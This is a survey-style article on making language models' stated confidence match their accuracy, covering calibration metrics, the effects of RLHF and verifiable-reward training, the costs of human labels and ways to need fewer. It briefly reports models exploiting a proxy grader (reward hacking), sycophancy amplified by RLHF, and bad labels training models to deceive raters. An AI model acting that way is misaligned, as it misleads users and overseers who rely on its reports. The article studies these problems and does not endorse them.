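# Training language models to be calibrated, with and without human feedback

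## What calibration means and how chat models are trained

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It is calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. If it gives a large set of answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them should be correct. Weather forecasters have long judged themselves this way. It should rain on about seven in ten of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration matters for chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little but its tone to go by.

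Developers have largely used human comparisons and grades of a chat model's answers to shape how sure it sounds. Collecting these judgements is slow and expensive, and the people making them disagree with each other and tend to prefer answers that express no doubt. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train calibration with fewer human judgements, or with none.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in three ways. The first is to use its token probabilities. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" serves as its confidence in B. The second is to prompt the model for a percentage. The third is to look at its ordinary wording, which may include "almost certainly", a hedge (an expression of doubt) such as "I'm not sure", or abstention,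 where the model declines to answer. Researchers call the confidence a model states in its output, as a number or in words, verbalized confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its verbalized confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, and that users see only the text.

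Token probabilities are also harder to use as a measure of confidence when an answer is longer than a single letter, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split its probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling each model 50 times per question, grouping the replies by meaning, and using the largest group's share as the confidence.

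Nuance is broader than calibration. It means giving considerations their proper weight, stating what is disputed, and stating the conditions under which a claim holds. A nuanced answer on whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs would discuss the size of the rise, local wages and the disagreement among economists, and nobody could mark the whole answer right or wrong. Calibration on factual questions is much easier to measure. It requires a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and an answer key settles the verdict for a trivia question or a sum. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard both confidence and correctness as still undefined for open-ended text, and reducing a long answer to one verdict discards the qualifications that made it nuanced. Most experiments therefore use short factual questions, and a good result on these is weak evidence about how a model handles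 a contested question.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 at 60% confidence, and 30 of those are right. The 60% group is perfectly calibrated, but the 90% group is right only 80% of the time, so the model is overconfident there by 10 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers, which here gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Real confidences are more scattered, so researchers sort them into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and the choice of bins somewhat affects the result.

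The Brier score evaluates each answer separately. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers, and lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the 100 answers is 0.4 + 8.1 + 4.8 + 7.2 = 20.5, so the Brier score is 0.205.

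A model that gets the same 70 answers right but gives 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Its Brier score, 0.21, barely reflects the difference. A footnote in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, a system that guesses yes or no at random and always outputs 50%, which has a perfect ECE.

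AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. Unlike ECE, AUROC does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy. It depends only on the ranking of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged.

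| Confidence on 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| The same answers, with the 90% lowered to 80% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

Correcting the overconfidence improves the Brier score by only 0.005, so a small difference in that score can correspond to a large error in what a user reads.

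The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which matters for training. A proper scoring rule has its best expected value when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, the penalty is lowest when q = p. The absolute gap between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected gap is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the model states 100%. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, as the model that states 70% for everything shows.

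### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages, and human judgement enters each stage differently. In pre-training, they fit the model to a very large body of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the actual next token. People contribute only by having written that text. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This is a proper scoring rule, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this is why calibration can emerge although nobody trains for it. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from it in all such cases would lower the penalty, and long training should make such an easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can predict, before its first token, how its own answer is likely to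 come out. It does not imply that the model will be accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for a well-fitted pre-trained model. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on example conversations, so that the model answers a question when it might otherwise have added more questions like it. Early pipelines relied heavily on answers that people carefully wrote by hand, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and hard tasks. Some researchers use "instruction tuning" for this stage alone and others for everything after pre-training, which has confused the debate over where in training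 calibration goes wrong.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each choice is a label. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, because it only has to be better than the alternative and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record how much confidence the answer deserved.

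Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers can be checked without human raters. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs its code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. People still have to supply problems with reliable answers, but they don't judge the outputs. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model produces a group of answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now the standard way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The basic reward doesn't take the model's confidence into account, but researchers have since built rewards that do, using proper scoring rules.

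### What the later stages do to calibration

The best-known evidence that the later stages of training can damage calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023. They compare the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The points lay close to the diagonal where confidence equals accuracy before those stages, and well away from it afterwards.

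*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but that a single temperature adjustment, which flattens all the probabilities by a fixed factor, largely fixed the problem on several separate tests. RLHF seems to have exaggerated this model's confidence without making it uninformative, though the paper warns that more intensive training might do harm that no such adjustment can undo.

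RLHF exaggerates confidence because, as Tian and colleagues observe, it encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer, whereas pre-training encourages it to match how often each answer occurs. If "A" has an 80% chance of being right and "B" 20%, raters will be most pleased if the model answers "A" every time. The probability of "A" then rises towards 100%, although the evidence for it has not changed. Asking the model for its confidence may still recover the 80%.

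Tian and colleagues tested whether asking chat models to state their confidence improves calibration. They put about 2,800 questions on trivia, science and common misconceptions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, and compared each model's stated confidence with its own probability, estimated from ten sampled answers. For ChatGPT on trivia, stated confidence lowered ECE from 0.140 to 0.068. On science questions, a single guess with a percentage lowered it only from 0.256 to 0.234, but four guesses with a percentage each lowered it to 0.065. ECE fell furthest on the misconceptions, from 0.451 to 0.125, when the model chose a phrase such as "almost certain" and the researchers replaced each phrase with its measured accuracy on a separate set of questions. Four guesses with percentages lowered it only to 0.203. For Claude 1 and Llama 2 on trivia, stated confidence improved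 ECE but was worse than the sampled probabilities at identifying which answers to trust. Asking for confidence recovered part of the lost calibration, and more of it in the GPT models than in the others.

Newer work on open models is less encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pre-trained and chat versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. Post-training (everything after pre-training) raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised ECE, measured from token probabilities, by 13.1 points. The usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. In all six chat models, stated percentages were less well calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.41 against 0.11 for the larger Llama. This test was harsher than Tian's, since each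 model had to rate all four options separately and three of them were always wrong, but it shows that asking a model for its confidence does not always fix calibration. The paper attributes part of the problem to "ownership bias". A model's reported confidence is 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how one asks, when an answer appears as its own reply than when the identical answer appears in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message narrows the calibration gap between the pre-trained and chat versions without any retraining.

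Findings conflict on which training stage harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning and found that adding RLHF did no significant further harm. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the supervised version stayed fairly close to the pre-trained one in calibration, while the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. Their theory may reconcile these results, because it predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and the 2023 paper found that poorly distributed synthetic training data did more harm. For the supervised stage, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in each token, reduced calibration error with a negligible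 effect on accuracy.

The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models more overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its reasoning improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also prove that, unless something in the training rewards variety, the best-scoring model puts all its probability on a single correct answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often drop sharply after this kind of training and that the model attempts far more questions. Kalai and colleagues attribute this habit to marking schemes that give one point for a right answer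 and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help.

It is harder to establish how well calibrated current commercial models are, because their makers seldom publish the figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results from outside tests are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

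Models are more overconfident on much harder questions. When Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, first appeared, models typically got under 10% right with calibration errors above 80%. In April 2025 Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported clearly lower errors for those two models. The model now at the top of the leaderboard gets 54.8% right with an error of 39%, which is not far below the roughly 45% error of a model with the same accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer. The runner-up is better calibrated, with 46.5% right and an error of 20%. The organisers kept only questions that several leading models had got wrong. This filter favours questions on which models are confidently wrong, so these figures probably overstate how overconfident the same models are in everyday use.

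## Why calibration takes many human labels and how to need fewer

In principle, people could train a chat model to state the right amount of confidence by checking its answers and using a proper scoring rule to reward confidence that matched the results. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jacob Hilton explained on the forum LessWrong why this was hard in practice. Hilton had led WebGPT, OpenAI's project to train a model to answer questions using web search. In a reply, someone who appears to be Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, mostly agreed and added another reason.

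The problem starts in pre-training, which doesn't reward a model for writing "I don't know" when it doesn't know. The model learns to continue a text as its author would have. The author of an article on a small town has looked up its population, so the article gives a number, and the model scores better by guessing a number than by saying it doesn't know. Pre-training does encourage calibrated token probabilities, so the model may spread probability sensibly over many possible numbers, but the text it generates contains only one.

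Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen the habit, because a model trained on example answers containing facts it never learned learns to make confident statements about things it doesn't know. Developers can reduce this by matching the examples to what the model seems to know. Reinforcement learning is then the first stage that can penalize a model for being confidently wrong, and Hilton thought the model would learn from this slowly because the reward is noisy. A model needs far fewer examples to learn a simple rule, such as sounding unsure on every hard mathematics problem, than to learn how sure to be on each one.

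Even a perfectly calibrated model that hedged whenever its confidence fell below 95% could be wrong on up to 5% of its unhedged answers. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but make the model hedge on more correct answers. To balance the two, Hilton (2022) proposed in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that a model should express uncertainty about claims that might be untrue, unless most people would find the hedge unreasonable. Under this proposal, 99.9% of the model's unhedged claims should be free of falsehoods that it could have been expected to avoid.

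### What a comparison leaves out

The reply adds a reason that concerns the size of rewards. How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when p is above L/(1 + L). If L is 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If L is 19, it should be more than 95% sure. In both cases, a rater who compares the three outputs in pairs will rank the right answer first, "I don't know" second and the wrong answer last, so the developer can't tell from the labels which threshold the rater wanted.

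In RLHF, the reward model gives every answer a score. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two scores, so the gap a − b is the logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A. If raters prefer the right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" to the wrong answer 95% of the time, the gaps are about 2.2 and 2.9, and the model gets a higher expected score by answering whenever it is more than 57% sure. But these gaps measure how consistently raters choose, which is a poor guide to how much an error matters. Nearly every rater would prefer "I don't know" to either a wrong date for a battle or a wrong dose of a drug, so the two errors would get about the same penalty.

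*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which counting preferences picks the wrong model. Raters prefer model B on two prompts out of three, but model A is better overall because it corrects a critical medical error on the third. The paper proposes giving raters a fixed budget across all the prompts and asking how much they would pay for the better answer to each. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose a milder change, a reward model that can also learn from ties and from judgements such as "slightly better", which two-way labels discard. Raters often supply this information already. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that the early Claude models used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but that almost everyone reduces such ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

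### How many labels it takes to see overconfidence

Some of the noise would remain even if raters marked every answer correctly and the developer used a proper scoring rule. If a model is right on 80% of questions, a version that states 90% confidence has an expected Brier score that is worse by (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 than a version that states 80%. On a single question the difference is much bigger, and four times out of five the overconfident version scores better. It scores 0.01 against 0.04 when the answer is right, which is better by 0.03, and 0.81 against 0.64 when the answer is wrong, which is worse by 0.17.

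The average of these differences is 0.2 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.01, and their standard deviation is 0.08. Over n labels, the standard error of the average is 0.08/√n. It takes 256 labels for an average of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

| Stated confidence when the true chance is 80% | Expected loss in Brier score | Standard deviation on one question | Labels needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
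| 90% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 256 |
| 85% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 1,024 |
| 81% | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 25,600 |

In general, the number of labels needed is 16p(1 − p)/e², where e is the error in the stated confidence, so halving the error quadruples the number needed. These figures are also too low to detect the error reliably. With 256 labels, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, and catching it four times out of five would take about 520 labels.

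All of this assumes that the model's calibration error is the same on every question. If a model is overconfident by 10 points on everything, 256 labels are enough to detect it. If it is overconfident about law, underconfident about chemistry, and has a different error in each of 55 other subjects, then collecting 256 labels per subject takes 14,592 labels. The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends heavily on how much of what the model learns about calibration in one subject carries over to others, which is an empirical question.

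Wrong labels also bias the model's stated confidence, and collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of answers at random. Answers that are right 80% of the time will then be marked right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and a proper scoring rule will train the model to state 74%. If raters instead recognise every right answer but also accept a fifth of the wrong ones, which seems more likely when the wrong answers are fluent, the model will learn to state 84%.

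Hilton made the same distinction in 2022. Hilton's "wild" guess was that about 100 times as much RLHF, with careful attention to the rewards, would be plenty to get the models of the time to express calibrated uncertainty well. That increase is smaller than it sounds because RLHF used very little data. WebGPT needed about 20,000 comparisons, while GPT-3 had pre-trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 15 million per comparison. Hilton still thought developers should put the quality of labels ahead of their quantity. Too few labels leave the model close to its pre-trained behaviour, but systematically wrong labels train it to deceive its raters. Hilton suspected that such labels caused only a minority of the false statements models were making at the time.

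Label quality is also harder to maintain in larger datasets. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* points out that developers can scrutinise every item if a method needs little data, but have to delegate if it needs a lot, which requires training materials, quality control and defences against deliberate errors. Ordinary carelessness can do serious harm at that scale, even if the training method is sound.

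### What a label costs

The WebGPT comparisons were expensive. Hilton wrote later that the contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree, worked from a 17-page manual and had to pass a trial that staff checked by hand. They spent about 10 minutes on each comparison, using sources the model had found. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons take about 3,300 hours, and a hundred times as many would take about 330,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for some 170 people. Hilton thought the cost of RLHF might rise by less than a hundredfold, because most of it was staff time and computing.

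Easy comparisons take much less time. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), online workers took 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers to an everyday instruction, so 1,000 comparisons took 8 to 17 hours. The workers' time is only part of what a developer pays for. Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches of human data at about $500,000, and developers discard much of the first batches because they are still settling their goals and methods. Vendors have limited capacity and favour well-known clients with large budgets.

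Long answers take longer to label because a rater has more to check. If an answer contains 20 factual claims and each takes two minutes to look up, one label takes 40 minutes. The label is also less useful. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, the answer has only a 36% chance of being error-free, so an honest rater would mark most such answers wrong, and the mark wouldn't show which claims should have been hedged.

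Specialist answers cost more to label because few people can judge them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, give the example of deciding whether complex software has a subtle security hole. Their experiments price a good label at $1 for convenience, but they say the labels they have in mind cost orders of magnitude more. Specialists also miss flaws. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT training data that raters called "flawless" contained flaws.

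Raters also disagree with each other. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time. If raters depart from the majority's choice independently and equally often on every pair, this implies that about one label in six goes against the majority. When the difference between two answers is small, errors at that rate roughly double the number of labels needed to detect it. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compare public preference datasets by size, label noise and how much information they contain, and point out that many developers depend on the same few datasets.

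But disagreement isn't always a mistake. Lambert lists whether it is noise or signal as an open question, and notes that a person's preferences change over time and with the framing of the choice. For a model that has to learn nuance, a split among well-informed raters is useful evidence that a question is contested, and a label that records only the majority's choice discards that evidence.

### Fewer good labels or many cheap ones

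A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few accurate labels or many cheaper, less accurate ones. Mallen and Belrose studied this tradeoff on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They took the accurate labels from the datasets' own answers and used a very small language model to produce the cheap ones, which they priced at $0.10 each. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones.

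Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, and buying only good ones worked best with $1,024 or more. Between those budgets, a mixture did better than either alone. Accuracy rose from 70% on a budget of about $65 to 77% on $257, 82% on $1,025 and 87% on $4,097. Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy on the $65 budget to 75% at no extra cost, but made little difference on the larger budgets. Larger models needed fewer labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a different test with about ten good examples.

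So Hilton's preference for quality holds once a developer can afford enough good labels, but at very small budgets a larger number of rough labels helps more. The experiment measured only whether the model classified answers correctly. Rough labels that raise accuracy could still distort confidence, as the 74% and 84% examples show.

Ye and colleagues tested what happens when all the human input is unreliable, both the example answers for supervised fine-tuning and the comparisons that follow. They simulated careless people with small language models, which supervised larger ones on mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions. Fine-tuning on the flawed examples still worked fairly well, and the larger model ended up more accurate than its supervisor. DPO on the flawed comparisons then added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse, though it helped when the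 comparisons were reliable.

They trace the failure to a setting in DPO that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If developers let it move freely, it learns to exploit the mistakes in the comparisons. If they hold it close, it can't unlearn the errors that it picked up from the bad examples. Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the examples:

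1. Split the example answers into two halves and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions that it did not train on.
3. Ask raters to choose between the old answer and the new one.
4. Replace an old answer where the raters prefer the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the examples per round.
5. Train a fresh model from the beginning on the improved examples, then repeat.

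Refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings. The researchers then tested both methods with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and gave 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds for each method. One participant had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped natural forest, and another chose the model's correct explanation to replace it. Refinement kept improving the model, while DPO improved it slowly or levelled off. People's comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable in this trial, since the results most resembled the simulation with bad examples and good comparisons. The raters' choices also mattered, because replacing examples with the model's answers without asking anyone made the model worse.

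The study didn't measure calibration, but the method might help with one of the causes Hilton named, because example answers a model writes itself are less likely to contain facts it doesn't know. It is much less certain whether raters would accept a model's "I don't know" in place of a person's confident answer, since many raters dislike hedges.

### Choosing which answers to compare

A reward model learns little from many comparisons because it could already have predicted their results. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to collect only informative comparisons. Their baseline was the usual "offline" procedure, which collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting model, then trains the reward model and the chat model. Their procedure updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so raters always judge answers from the latest chat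 model.

To choose which answers raters should compare, they added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to another. For each prompt, the chat model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.". Earlier systems trained in small steps had eventually collapsed, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

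With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000. A curve fitted to the results projects that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. Only the tenfold gain was measured, since no experiment used close to a billion comparisons.

All of these comparisons came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human choices. The same model judged the final models. Its preferences are fixed and it answers at once, whereas human raters differ, tire and change their minds. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 would take more than 300 rounds, and with human raters, training would have to wait for each round. The study also measured how often the simulated rater preferred the new model to the old one, not calibration. If raters reward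 false confidence, a method that needs only a tenth of the labels to learn their preferences will also need only a tenth of the labels to learn false confidence.

A developer could still use the idea for calibration, to choose which answers to check for correctness. Mallen and Belrose tried something like this. They trained the model on cheap labels, then used the good labels on the examples where its prediction was closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and at larger budgets it made no difference. Correcting overconfidence would also require checking some of the answers the model gives with high confidence, and this rule would skip most of them.

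### Written comments from experts

An expert who reads a long answer learns much more than which of two answers is better. A reviewer might notice that a medical answer treats one small trial as settled evidence, and a comparison would reduce that to a single choice. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how far written comments could stretch a small amount of expert time. (This is Christine Ye, and the label refinement study was led by Yaowen Ye.)

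The researchers trained two models on tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for experiments in AI safety research. A much stronger model, Claude Opus, stood in for the human expert and gave each piece a long written assessment and a score. Since an expert couldn't grade every output in training, a copy of the weaker model did the routine grading as a proxy. The researchers trained against this proxy and periodically collected new expert assessments to improve it. For comparison, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments, and measured how much of that improvement the methods using fewer assessments recovered.

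Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's prompt recovered up to 35% of the improvement, with 50 times fewer assessments for the stories and 30 times fewer for the plans. The guidance didn't help with the plans, because the proxy recovered 39% without it. Fine-tuning the proxy on the written assessments worked much better. For the stories, it recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the plans, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer.

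The expert's written comments were essential. When the researchers trained the proxy on the expert's scores alone, the story model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps, every time they updated it. A proxy that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that also had the scores. Experts could therefore skip the scores, which people find hard to assign consistently, and explain what is wrong instead. When the researchers put the expert's assessments in the proxy's prompt, choosing outputs on which the proxy was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random. This contrasts with the results of Asghari and colleagues, though it was a much smaller test, with five to ten assessments from a pool of about 100.

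Even the fine-tuning runs that used the fewest assessments began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert needed half an hour for each 1,000-word plan, the first 3,000 would take 1,500 hours. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and note that a language model is a simpler judge than a human expert. They also didn't test calibration. But this kind of label can convey more nuance than a comparison, because an expert can write which claim was too confident and what that claim depends on.

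### Grading answers as right or wrong

For plain factual questions, marking each answer right or wrong takes much less work than comparing answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had six open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families answer about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, and graded the answers. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model to read a question with its proposed answer and predict whether the answer was correct. The probability the copy gives to "yes" is the confidence.

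They tested this on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, both as multiple choice and with the options removed so the model had to write an answer. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the methods that need no training, such as asking the model how sure it is. More examples helped further, though the gains shrank after about 5,000, and 1,000 worked almost as well as 20,000.

A small classifier that read the frozen model's internal state did fairly well on multiple choice but poorly on written answers, so the researchers had to adjust the model itself. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and penalised the adjusted model for drifting from the original's predictions. The penalty made the model's confidence percentages much more accurate, cutting the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. It barely changed how well the model ranked its answers, with AUROC rising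 from 70.2% to 71.6%.

An ECE of 10.8% is still a large error, about the size of the 10-point gap that takes 256 labels to detect. A thousand examples are too few to teach calibration separately in each of 57 subjects, so the model must have transferred most of what it learned between subjects. In tests, its estimates were about as good on the social sciences as elsewhere, though the training questions included almost none on them. Training on multiple choice also improved estimates for written answers, and the copies gave lower confidence on questions that have no known answer.

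The researchers also tested whether the model had learned to judge answers or only that some topics are hard. They kept the grades in the training data but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so the model could learn only from the questions. It did surprisingly well but clearly worse than with normal training, so the model uses both the topic and the answer. A model's knowledge of itself seems to matter less, since Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama's answers were right. A developer could therefore label one model's answers and train another to judge them.

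These findings make Hilton's guess of 100 times more RLHF look too high for short factual questions, where labels can record correctness directly and a pre-trained model already has much of the information needed to predict its errors. They don't settle the matter for chat models in general. Kapoor and colleagues get the confidence from a separate copy of the model and show it beside the answer, so the chat model's tone doesn't change. They leave combining the two in one model to future work and expect it to be difficult, because the correct labels would change as the model's answers changed during training.

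Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, reduced the need for labels further. They first trained a model to report, as its confidence, how consistent its answers are when it answers a question repeatedly, which requires no human labels. They then used a small number of graded answers to adjust that confidence to match the model's actual accuracy. With 1,000 graded answers, about 0.18% of the 560,000 in their full training set, the method came close to their best result with the full set. On MMLU questions, which were not part of the training, it also did better than training on graded answers alone.

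## Raters' dislike of hedging and how to correct for it

If most raters slightly prefer answers that express no doubt, collecting more labels doesn't help, because the reward model learns that preference more precisely.

Suppose two answers are equally good but one of them hedges, and raters choose the unhedged one 55% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, the unhedged answer's share would usually be between 45% and 65%, so a developer might not notice the preference. In a million comparisons, the share would usually be within about 0.1 points of 55%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model then scores the unhedged answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2.

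Training can turn this small gap into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but the result holds for any trait that the reward favours. RLHF usually trains a model to give high-scoring answers while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. The exact solution to that problem multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

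A gap of 0.2 therefore divides the odds of hedging by e^(0.2β). If the starting model hedges on 30% of its answers, it will hedge on 26% when β is 1, on 14% when β is 5, and on fewer than 1% when β is 20. Hedging also becomes rarer without any training if a developer samples several answers and shows the user only the one with the highest score. If every plain answer outscores every hedged one, even slightly, the best of four answers will contain a hedge only when all four do, which cuts the share of hedged answers from 30% to 0.8%. Both calculations assume that the hedged and plain answers would otherwise score the same.

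### What raters choose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced the preference through the models and datasets of 2023. They asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 284 exam questions using 49 different prompts. The models almost never said how sure they were when asked a plain question. With the other prompts, most of which asked for some expression of certainty, 20% of answers contained an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the wording was somewhat informative, but nearly half of the emphatic answers were wrong. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, hedges outnumbered emphatic phrases before RLHF, and emphatic phrases outnumbered hedges afterwards.

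The researchers then examined four sets of comparisons used for an open-source reward model, including OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, which used phrases like "I'm 100% certain". They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

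These counts don't show how much of the dislike is a mistake. If hedged answers are wrong more often, as they were in the researchers' test of the nine models, a rater who ignored tone and always picked the right answer would also reject hedged texts more often than plain ones. To isolate the bias, researchers have to change the tone deliberately and check the facts separately.

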